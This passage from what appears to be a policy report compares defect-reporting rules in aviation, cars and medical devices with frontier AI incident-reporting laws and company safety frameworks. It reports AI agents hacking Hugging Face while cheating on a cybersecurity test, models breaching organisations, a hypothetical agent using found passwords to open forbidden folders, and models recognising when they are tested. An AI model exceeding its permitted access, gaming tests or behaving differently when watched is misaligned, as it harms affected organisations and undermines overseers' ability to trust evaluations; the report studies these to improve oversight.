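But a Gujarat auditor had an easier task than a safety board. The law listed the pollutants and set numerical limits for most of them, and a second team could measure the same chimney days later. Boeing could not have measured in 2007 whether the damage to the MD-11 engine mount was dangerous. Its board had to predict what would happen to many aircraft over many years, and two honest engineers could have disagreed. The auditors also visited a plant for about a day in each of three seasons, while an outsider might need months to understand an aircraft's structure. Duflo and colleagues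 accept that longer assignments may suit complicated work, such as that of a financial auditor who has to learn a client's books.

Back-checks probably carry over better than random assignment. A regulator could randomly pick some of the defects a company has cleared and ask engineers with no tie to the company to repeat the analysis. Companies wouldn't know which files the regulator would choose. These engineers couldn't establish the truth as reliably as a second water sample can, but they could find missing evidence, poor calculations and conclusions the file doesn't support.

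Familiarity can also weaken checks that the company doesn't pay for. Ball writes in The Conversation that sending a new FDA inspector to each plant inspection would make inspections significantly more useful, for under $1 million a year. Ball's claim is about factory inspections, though, and a new inspector may miss a slow change that a returning one would recognise.

### How fast is the car regulator?

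Giving the decision to a regulator removes the company's conflict of interest but can add delay. NHTSA aims to finish a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, within 120 days, and an engineering analysis, the more detailed second stage, within a year. The DOT Office of Inspector General sampled 27 investigations of various types from 2018 and 2019, and 26 missed their targets. The preliminary evaluations had been open for 617 days on average and the engineering analyses for 1,001.

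The auditors also checked eight investigations from 2021, and seven had missed their targets. Preliminary evaluations averaged 296 days, far fewer than in the older cases, but the final average must be higher because half of the eight cases were still open when the auditors counted. Eleven of the 27 older cases were open too. The samples are small, and they may overrepresent NHTSA's hardest cases because manufacturers often issue recalls in clear-cut cases before NHTSA investigates.

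NHTSA's staff blamed delays on limited resources, a surge in correspondence, slow approvals by managers, and manufacturers' requests for more time. They also said leaders took extra time to word petition rejections tactfully. Adding staff didn't obviously help, since the defect office grew from 54 employees to 88 between 2016 and 2021 while the number of investigations it opened stayed nearly constant.

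NHTSA's records were poor as well. Documents were missing from 22 of 24 relevant files in the older sample. Staff had left the urgency score out of 41% of the records on possible defects, including some about fires and fuel leaks. An outsider trying to check why the agency had dropped a possible defect would therefore face some of the same difficulties as with a company's files.

Regulators also don't always recognise a danger in the information they hold. The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* (2015) reports that an earlier audit found NHTSA had information linking the GM ignition switch to fatal accidents by 2007, seven years before the recall. The case shows that a second decision-maker adds little if it can't use the information it receives. It doesn't show that either GM or NHTSA was the better judge, because GM knew more and also failed to act.

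### Mistakes that nobody counts

A study of recall speed leaves out every defect that a company wrongly cleared and never recalled, so a secretive company can look quick. Suppose a company has ten dangerous defects, recalls five after 30 days each and hides the rest. Its average delay is 30 days. If a new safety director finds the other five after three years and recalls them, the average rises to about 560 days, nearly 20 times as long, even though the company has become more honest.

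Counting reports has a similar problem, because more reports can mean more dangerous products, a lower threshold for reporting, or a better search for faults. Companies and hospitals also miss or leave out a great deal. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Medical Device Reporting and Investigation* gives an estimate that as few as 0.5% of medical device errors were reported in 1996, and warns that the number of reports in the FDA's database doesn't match the number of actual events.

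Outsiders rarely hear of a cleared defect unless it injures someone, so researchers usually have to start from known disasters. Knowing the outcome makes the file look damning. Researchers rarely see the hundreds of similar files in which the same reasoning turned out to be right, so they can't tell whether a warning sign such as a missing test predicts a mistake or is simply common.

A random sample of cleared defects would avoid this problem, but it would have to be fairly large. If reviewers examined 300 files and found no mistakes, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all the cleared files were wrong. To compare two arrangements, they would need roughly 2,300 files from each to have a good chance of distinguishing a 2% error rate from a 1% rate. Aviation might supply that many, since Boeing alone sends the FAA about 4,000 reports a year, but a small device maker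 could not. The reviewers would also need records from outside the file. Boeing's 2007 review of the MD-11 bearing didn't include the cracked lug, so anyone who reread only that review would have missed it too.

### Comparisons still to be made

The existing evidence compares managers facing the same hypothetical defect, the same firm's recalls under different boards, and auditors paid by different parties. The auditor result, from Gujarat, is the most secure but the least like a judgement about a defect. The NHTSA figures can't show whether the agency is slower than companies, because nobody has timed both on the same defects.

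None of these studies tests the main differences between the laws on defects. They don't compare a named officer with a committee, or a duty that begins with a company's good-faith decision with one that begins when a reasonable person would suspect danger. They also don't measure whether the threat of prison makes executives report sooner or avoid learning about defects. Comparing industries wouldn't settle these questions, because products such as aircraft parts and coffee pots differ in much more than the laws that cover them.

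Changes in the rules give researchers a better chance of answering this question. Once American aircraft manufacturers have adopted the safety management systems that the FAA now requires, researchers could compare how the same companies handled similar defects before and after. Rules also differ between countries. Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang point out in *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects* that the American car regulator publicly announces all its ongoing investigations, while the British regulator follows a different policy. Many carmakers sell similar models in both countries, so researchers could check where the same defect came to light first. They would still need records of the defects that companies had cleared, which companies have little reason to share unless a regulator requires it.

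## Who may clear a flaw in a frontier AI model today?

Developers of frontier AI have to publish some safety judgements that companies in older industries can keep in their files. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish a summary of how they assessed the most serious risks of each new model they release and what they concluded, even if they found the risks to be low. But if someone finds a flaw after the release, the developer makes the first decision about whether to report it. The law doesn't require anyone outside the company to review a decision not to report.

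### What counts as a reportable incident?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year count as "large" and have extra duties. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws with the same thresholds, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

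All three laws concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A model that gave patients the wrong drug dose would fall outside the definition however many died, because bad medical advice is not one of these behaviours.

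Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these:

- theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), or unauthorised access to them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

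Only the entry on deception covers a danger that hasn't yet harmed anyone. Engineers might find that a simple trick makes a released model ignore its safeguards and answer questions about biological weapons. The developer could wait to report it until somebody had used the trick to cause harm, unless it had promised something stricter in its own safety rules. A carmaker that decided its brakes had a dangerous defect would have to report it even if nobody had crashed.

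Deciding whether an event belongs on the list can also be difficult. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves) hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, as described in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage give the dates:

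| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish reports |

The victim disclosed the attack publicly before OpenAI knew that its own models were involved. If the attack was a critical safety incident and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, its report to California was due by 4 August. But OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the attack injured nobody and fell far short of a catastrophe. That would leave the entry on deception, and they could dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI or whether a test of hacking skill was "designed to elicit" an escape. Outsiders can't look up whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's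 public records law.

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency (July 2026). The gap of up to three months shows how long a developer can be the only party able to connect an intrusion to its model. Anthropic didn't necessarily withhold anything during that time, since it may not have noticed the breaches earlier.

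### When does the deadline start?

California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it. A company might know about an event for weeks before deciding that it fits the definition, and could claim that it discovered the incident only then. Judge Jackson's ruling in the X-car case closed a similar loophole for carmakers.

Under New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and negotiated changes to it. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

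The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also sets a 72-hour deadline and uses only the reasonable-belief test. This test is close to the American rule on consumer products, but the New York and Illinois deadlines depend on a belief that an incident has already happened, not that one could. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

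The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2% of the minimum revenue that qualifies a developer as "large". New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for violations after the first. California's SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but its penalty clause covers only large ones. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

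### Can a regulator check a decision not to report?

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers file, but the law doesn't require a developer to record why it decided not to file one. American medical device rules do require manufacturers to keep such a record for repairs they don't report.

SB 53 gives officials some other ways to learn about a doubtful decision. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, normally every three months, even when it finds little danger. Members of the public can also report an incident, as Hugging Face could have done.

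A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, though it has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. A published claim that a model is safe enough is therefore open to legal challenge, but the rule doesn't cover a decision that the company never mentions.

The law protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they have reasonable cause to believe there is a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and report it to the attorney general. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and share those reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. If an employee had used the channel, the board would find it harder to claim it didn't know about the warning.

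### What Europe requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the products built on them. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A single death can count as a serious incident, as can serious harm to property or the environment. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

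A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 adds deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A serious cyberattack by a model could therefore be reportable in Europe within five days even if it fell outside California's definition. How the code applies to a model still being tested is less clear.

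Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each such model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. The office can ask for more information or run its own tests on the model, but the developer does not need the office's approval to release it.

Article 52 of the Act comes closer to an application for clearance. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission then decides. GM was in a similar position when it petitioned NHTSA to exempt its airbags from a recall.

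Article 6 gives providers more freedom, but it covers systems for particular uses such as hiring or credit scoring. A provider may conclude that a system on the Act's high-risk list doesn't pose a significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people. The provider must document its assessment before selling the system and give it to a national authority on request, so here the law does require a written negative determination.

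The original Act also required the provider to register the system in a public EU database. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement in 2025, but the Council wanted to keep it, and the amended Act appears to have kept it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendments had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Until those duties begin, a provider gains little from the exemption.

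| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Who decides first | Trigger | Deadline | Review of a decision not to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Developer | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None required; the attorney general can sue |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Developer | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 if imminent | None required; the attorney general can sue |
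| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Starts 1 January 2027, audits a year later | Developer | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 if imminent | None required; an auditor may look at the process |
| EU, Article 55 and code of practice | In force; the code is voluntary | Provider | A serious incident involving the model | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | The AI Office may investigate |
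| EU, Article 6 | High-risk duties postponed | Provider | Belief that a listed system is not high-risk | Written assessment before sale | A national authority may ask for the assessment |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Developer | None | None | An outside evaluator, if the company engages one |

### The auditors who arrive in 2028

Illinois was the first state to require large developers to hire an outside auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Each developer must be audited every year from January 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The lead auditor signs the report to certify its results, and the developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days.

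The auditor certifies whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section of the act, which covers the developer's safety framework, its published risk assessments and the accuracy of its statements. Incident reporting is in a different section, but the auditor can still review it indirectly, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer has to follow its framework. However, an auditor could sign a report finding full compliance without judging whether the developer was right to clear any particular flaw.

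The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Under a similar arrangement in Gujarat, auditors often passed plants that exceeded pollution limits. Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's outcome, but an auditor may still hope to be rehired the next year. The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary material, though the developer can forbid copying and restrict note-taking. The state receives only a redacted report.

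California approved two laws on outside assessment on 9 September 2026. *SB 813* (2026), in the chaptered text on GovBuddy, requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in AI risk. Using one is optional. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could show the jury a favourable audit, but the injured person could still argue that the auditor missed the flaw.

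The other law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits covered by the law. The auditor must give the client a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law's rules. The statement does not certify that the model is safe. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit.

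### Who signs off inside the companies?

Until those audits begin, most decisions about a model's dangers rest on rules the developers wrote for themselves. SB 53 gives these rules some legal force, because a large developer must publish its framework and can be fined for not following it. The developer can change the framework but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the final decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", the senior employee in charge of applying the policy. They share their reasoning with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. The February 2026 version added regular public risk reports and calls for outside experts to review them in some circumstances. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had also dropped its pledge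 to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can reverse the decision. The framework allows outside testing but does not always require it. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

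Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework names no single officer who may clear a flaw. When a model approaches a dangerous capability, company bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review the plan for dealing with it. For some risks, the company prepares a safety case before a wide release, and one of its own governance bodies decides whether the case is good enough.

All three companies make this decision internally. OpenAI's directors have the clearest power to overrule management, and Anthropic most clearly identifies who is responsible. Anthropic's officer has a title similar to that of a nuclear supplier's "responsible officer", but under SB 53 the company faces fines and the person who signs faces no personal penalty.

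### How do you show that a threshold was not crossed?

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. The judgment appears in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic's report on the models' abilities and risks. The report also says that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

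Both statements can be true, since a model may give a skilled team real help without enabling it to build a new kind of weapon. But the second statement depends on where Anthropic drew the line and how it interpreted its own tests. A developer can't ethically have people build the weapon as a test, so it has to combine indirect evidence, such as exams, planning exercises and specialists' opinions.

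An earlier Anthropic trial shows how much judgement this takes. In 2025, participants spent up to two days writing plans to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. It isn't obvious how much closer the higher score would bring anyone to a real weapon. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the higher of two danger levels but couldn't rule out the lower one, so it applied the lower level's protections as a precaution.

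Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to know whether you can learn much from test results beyond the specific settings of the test. This matters more when a model fails a dangerous task than when it completes one. Completing the task shows that the model can do it, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers used poor tools, asked in the wrong way or stopped too early.

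OpenAI dealt with this uncertainty differently in August 2026. It said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, Reuters reported. OpenAI acted as though the dangerous capability existed until evidence excluded it, whereas the managers who approved the Challenger launch acted as though the shuttle was safe until evidence showed it wasn't.

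Under this approach, a company that can never rule out a danger may restrict a harmless model indefinitely. The approach also does not specify what the restrictions should be. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that the model had reached the Critical level, and it began releasing the model two days later. It limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios. The Critical finding therefore led to restricted access, and OpenAI alone decided that the restrictions were sufficient.

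### The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI had already drawn criticism for how it interpreted its own framework. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as "High" in cyber capability, one level below Critical. This was again a precaution, as OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore SB 53. The group interpreted the framework to mean that a model rated High for cyber capability also needed safeguards in case it behaved deceptively or tried to sabotage its developer's work, and said OpenAI had released the model without them.

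OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model had both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone for long periods), and that its indirect tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. The company said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

The two sides largely agreed on the facts about the model but disagreed about what a sentence in the framework meant, so the dispute was over legal classification. OpenAI had written the sentence and was also the first to interpret it. If it had always intended that interpretation, it can fairly be criticized for not correcting the text before the release. But a developer isn't much constrained by a promise if it may explain what the promise meant after breaking it. Under SB 53, a court could decide what the framework required, but only if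 the attorney general brings a case.

### GPT-6.1 Astra stays inside

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal. This counts in favour of the internal process, because the company gave up a major launch over a safety result when no law required it to.

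The public learned about it from a newspaper, as with Boeing's flight-computer fault. California requires developers to publish a risk summary when they release a model, so an unreleased model doesn't need one. If OpenAI keeps using the model internally, its confidential summaries to the state should include any assessment of the resulting catastrophic risk.

A flaw found in testing GPT-6.1 Astra could also be present, to a lesser degree, in GPT-6 Astra, which customers already have, since the names suggest that the two models are closely related. The FAA has to consider whether a flaw in one aircraft is present in others of the same design, but none of the three state laws requires an AI developer to consider this for related models or to tell customers what it concludes.

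### What has happened to the September pledges?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed to do the same. On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed a document at the White House that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR describes the steps as voluntary. An executive order in June had already set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins.

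Anthropic had gone furthest by mid-October. It first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies already ran a joint business group and that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture could lose much more than its evaluation fee if it quarrels with Anthropic, though it may still do careful work.

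Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, looks more independent. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the six researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish their findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's permission. Anthropic can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

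METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but, like METR, can publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish.

Anthropic's staff may share almost anything with the METR researchers except customer data, legal material and details of the models' architecture, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. The legal exception could matter because if an AI company's lawyers ran the investigation of an incident, much of the analysis could become privileged.

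The small number of researchers is another limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. NHTSA's much larger defect office also fell behind, though it had a whole industry to cover. METR's researchers can embarrass Anthropic by publishing, but the announced terms don't let them block a release or overrule a finding that a flaw is acceptable.

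OpenAI was further behind. In October it said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and would give details in the coming weeks, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

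OpenAI disputed this, and it isn't clear from the published accounts who is right. A company can have good reason to discipline someone for leaking secrets to an outsider, but Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to evaluators. Even an evaluator who works inside the company depends on employees to point out which of thousands of documents describes the flaw.

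## Could AI safety attestations borrow these arrangements?

A hypothetical company has delivered an AI agent to its first customers. The agent sorts office documents, and each customer chooses which folders it may open. The company tests the agent in 10,000 runs. In two of them, the agent finds a password in a document and uses it to open a folder it has no permission to open. The company expects the agent to make 5 million runs a day once it is on general sale.

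If the tests match real use, a rate of 2 in 10,000 means about 1,000 breaches a day. Because that rate is based on only two failures, sampling error alone leaves a 95% range of roughly 120 to 3,600 a day. Even with no failures in 10,000 runs, the company could say with 95% confidence only that it expected fewer than about 1,500 breaches a day, because an agent with a true breach rate of 3 in 10,000 would still pass every run about 5% of the time. To get that limit down to one a day, the company would need about 15 million runs without a failure, as many as its customers would make in three days.

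An engineer could also honestly report a larger or smaller figure for the flaw, depending on what the company counts. The flaw affects 0.02% of runs, a tenth of the share of wheels that failed on GM's pickup trucks. But a customer who runs the agent ten times a day has about an even chance of a breach within a year.

The table shows what would happen if a legislature copied each industry's rules for AI agents and counted unauthorised access as a danger.

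| Rules copied from | Who decides first | By when | Who hears about the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The developer | 24 hours after it determines that the flaw is reportable, with no limit on the investigation | The regulator |
| Cars | The developer, in good faith | Five working days after it decides that the flaw is dangerous or, according to one court, should have decided | The regulator, then customers |
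| Nuclear parts | The developer's staff; a responsible officer must report a confirmed defect | 60 days to finish the evaluation or send an interim report | The regulator; customers instead, within five working days, if the developer can't judge the hazard |
| Medical devices | A qualified person, usually on the developer's staff | 30 days after the developer learns of the malfunction | The regulator |
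| Consumer goods | The developer decides whether the evidence is reportable, and the regulator judges the danger | 24 hours, after up to ten working days of investigation | The regulator; usually the public only if a recall follows |

A developer that sincerely thought the breaches harmless could avoid reporting them under the first two sets of rules, and probably under the nuclear and device rules if its reasons were sound. Under the consumer rule, it would probably have to report them within about two weeks. Without the assumption about unauthorised access, it might not have to report them under any of these rules, because the older laws mainly concern physical harm and opening the wrong folder doesn't injure anyone. California's list of critical AI incidents probably doesn't include such breaches either.

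### What AI developers could copy now

Legislators could copy the device rule on unreported repairs almost word for word and extend it to flaws the company leaves unrepaired. A developer that decided the folder breaches were harmless would have to write down what failed, how it estimated the rate and why it saw no danger, and a second person would review the reasons. Engineers already keep records of bugs, so this would add little work.

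A law could also name a responsible officer, since some developers already have a senior employee in a similar role. Unlike the nuclear rule, an AI law could require staff to report to the officer the problems they decide are not safety issues, as well as the defects they confirm.

The nuclear rule for suppliers that can't judge a hazard suits general-purpose AI particularly well. The developer knows how often its agent opens a forbidden folder but not whether the folder holds patients' records, which a hospital using the agent would know. If the developer had to tell its customers about the flaw within five working days, the hospital could switch the agent off before anyone had determined how dangerous it was.

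A rule with a low enough trigger and a deadline can require companies to report a possible defect before anyone agrees that it is dangerous. OpenAI has adopted a similar but much faster internal rule for pausing work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it set up automatic monitoring of its most capable models during training and testing. If the monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The rule sets a deadline for dismissing an alert and makes stopping the default, whereas under the aviation rule an aircraft can keep flying while the manufacturer investigates. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work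 it covers. The 30-minute rule doesn't require OpenAI to tell anyone outside the company.

### What AI still lacks

A nuclear engineer can compare a part with its purchase contract, but developers don't specify most of a model's behaviour in advance, because it emerges from training. The folder case is unusually easy to judge because the customer set the permissions and the agent exceeded them. But if a model gives a student slightly too much help with a chemistry question, nobody can point to a specification that it broke.

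The EU's AI Office can investigate models itself, but providers still partly decide what counts as compliance. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that developers decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these as decisions. A regulator with strong powers may therefore still be unable to say what a developer did wrong.

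Few accepted tests exist to settle such arguments. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that widening a test from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation to the result.

Failure statistics are also scarce. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. That is about one incident per 35,000 records. If the incidents were spread evenly, a random sample of 10,000 records would have missed all of them about 75% of the time. This rate doesn't apply to customers' use, because the breaches happened in test environments that mistakenly gave the models internet access. But it suggests that a flaw serious enough to cause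 a break-in can be too rare for an ordinary round of testing to find.

Outsiders more often learn how many incidents occurred without learning how many runs there were. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Even if he proves all 80, nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many tasks the agents performed.

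### When a model recognises the test

A crash test is informative partly because the car behaves the same way in a laboratory as on a road. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so its test results may not show how it behaves in use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell which were tests. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would pick out the test about 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's range, the newest model did best. Because the study asked the models directly, it doesn't show whether they consider the question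 unprompted or act on the answer.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when tested is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same. In another, researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. That technique could help an assessor, but only if the developer lets them work with the model's internals.

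In the folder case, an agent that behaved better under test would breach permissions more than 1,000 times a day in real use. Li and colleagues note that the error can also go the other way, because a model may misbehave after detecting that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. The company therefore might not know whether to raise or lower its estimate.

Assessors have already run into this problem. The non-profit Apollo Research lists its assessments of AI models on its page *Scheming research*, which says that in February 2026 it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. *A Calibrated Instrument* appears to describe the same refusal, which it says happened because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. In May, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before.

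An attestation could at least disclose that a model may recognise when it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on standard tests can mislead unless they specify which kind of test awareness was measured. OpenAI has suggested that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

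### Results that expire

A sound result can stop applying when the product changes. If the company lets its document agent make payments, the earlier 10,000 runs become weak evidence about what the agent will do with a stolen banking password. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It calls for auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and for the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

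This problem is easier in aviation because an airline can identify the software version on each aircraft and refuse it, as United did with U14. An AI developer can change a model for all its customers overnight. Even an assessment made just before release may cover a slightly different product than the one released; Apollo, for example, examined "near-final" versions of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4.

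### Access on the developer's terms

OpenAI signed agreements with the outside assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. It promised them "deep access", including to source code, training data and conversations with researchers. But *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessor's team and choose which employees the team speaks to. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

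The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and thought the work valuable, especially as OpenAI did it voluntarily. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed scope and search for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. But he concluded that the terms fell well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September. None of the four projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

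An assessor can depend on a developer even if the developer does not pay it. A non-profit that studies frontier models needs access to them, so it has a reason to avoid disputes that might stop the developer from inviting it back. A legal right of access would remove that dependence, but paying assessors from a central fund, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment, would not.

### AI systems checking AI systems

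The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR and Redwood Research had six days in total at OpenAI. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and they acknowledged in their report that the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI's own monitoring also sends possible violations to automated investigators.

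A second check adds less if both checkers make the same mistakes. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of breaches will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but two copies of one model may miss the same 10%. A model from another company might reduce the overlap, though developers train their models on much of the same text. Assessors could plant known breaches in the records and count how many the AI reviewer finds. This would give them an error rate only for the kinds of breach they had thought to plant.

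### Safety cases for AI models

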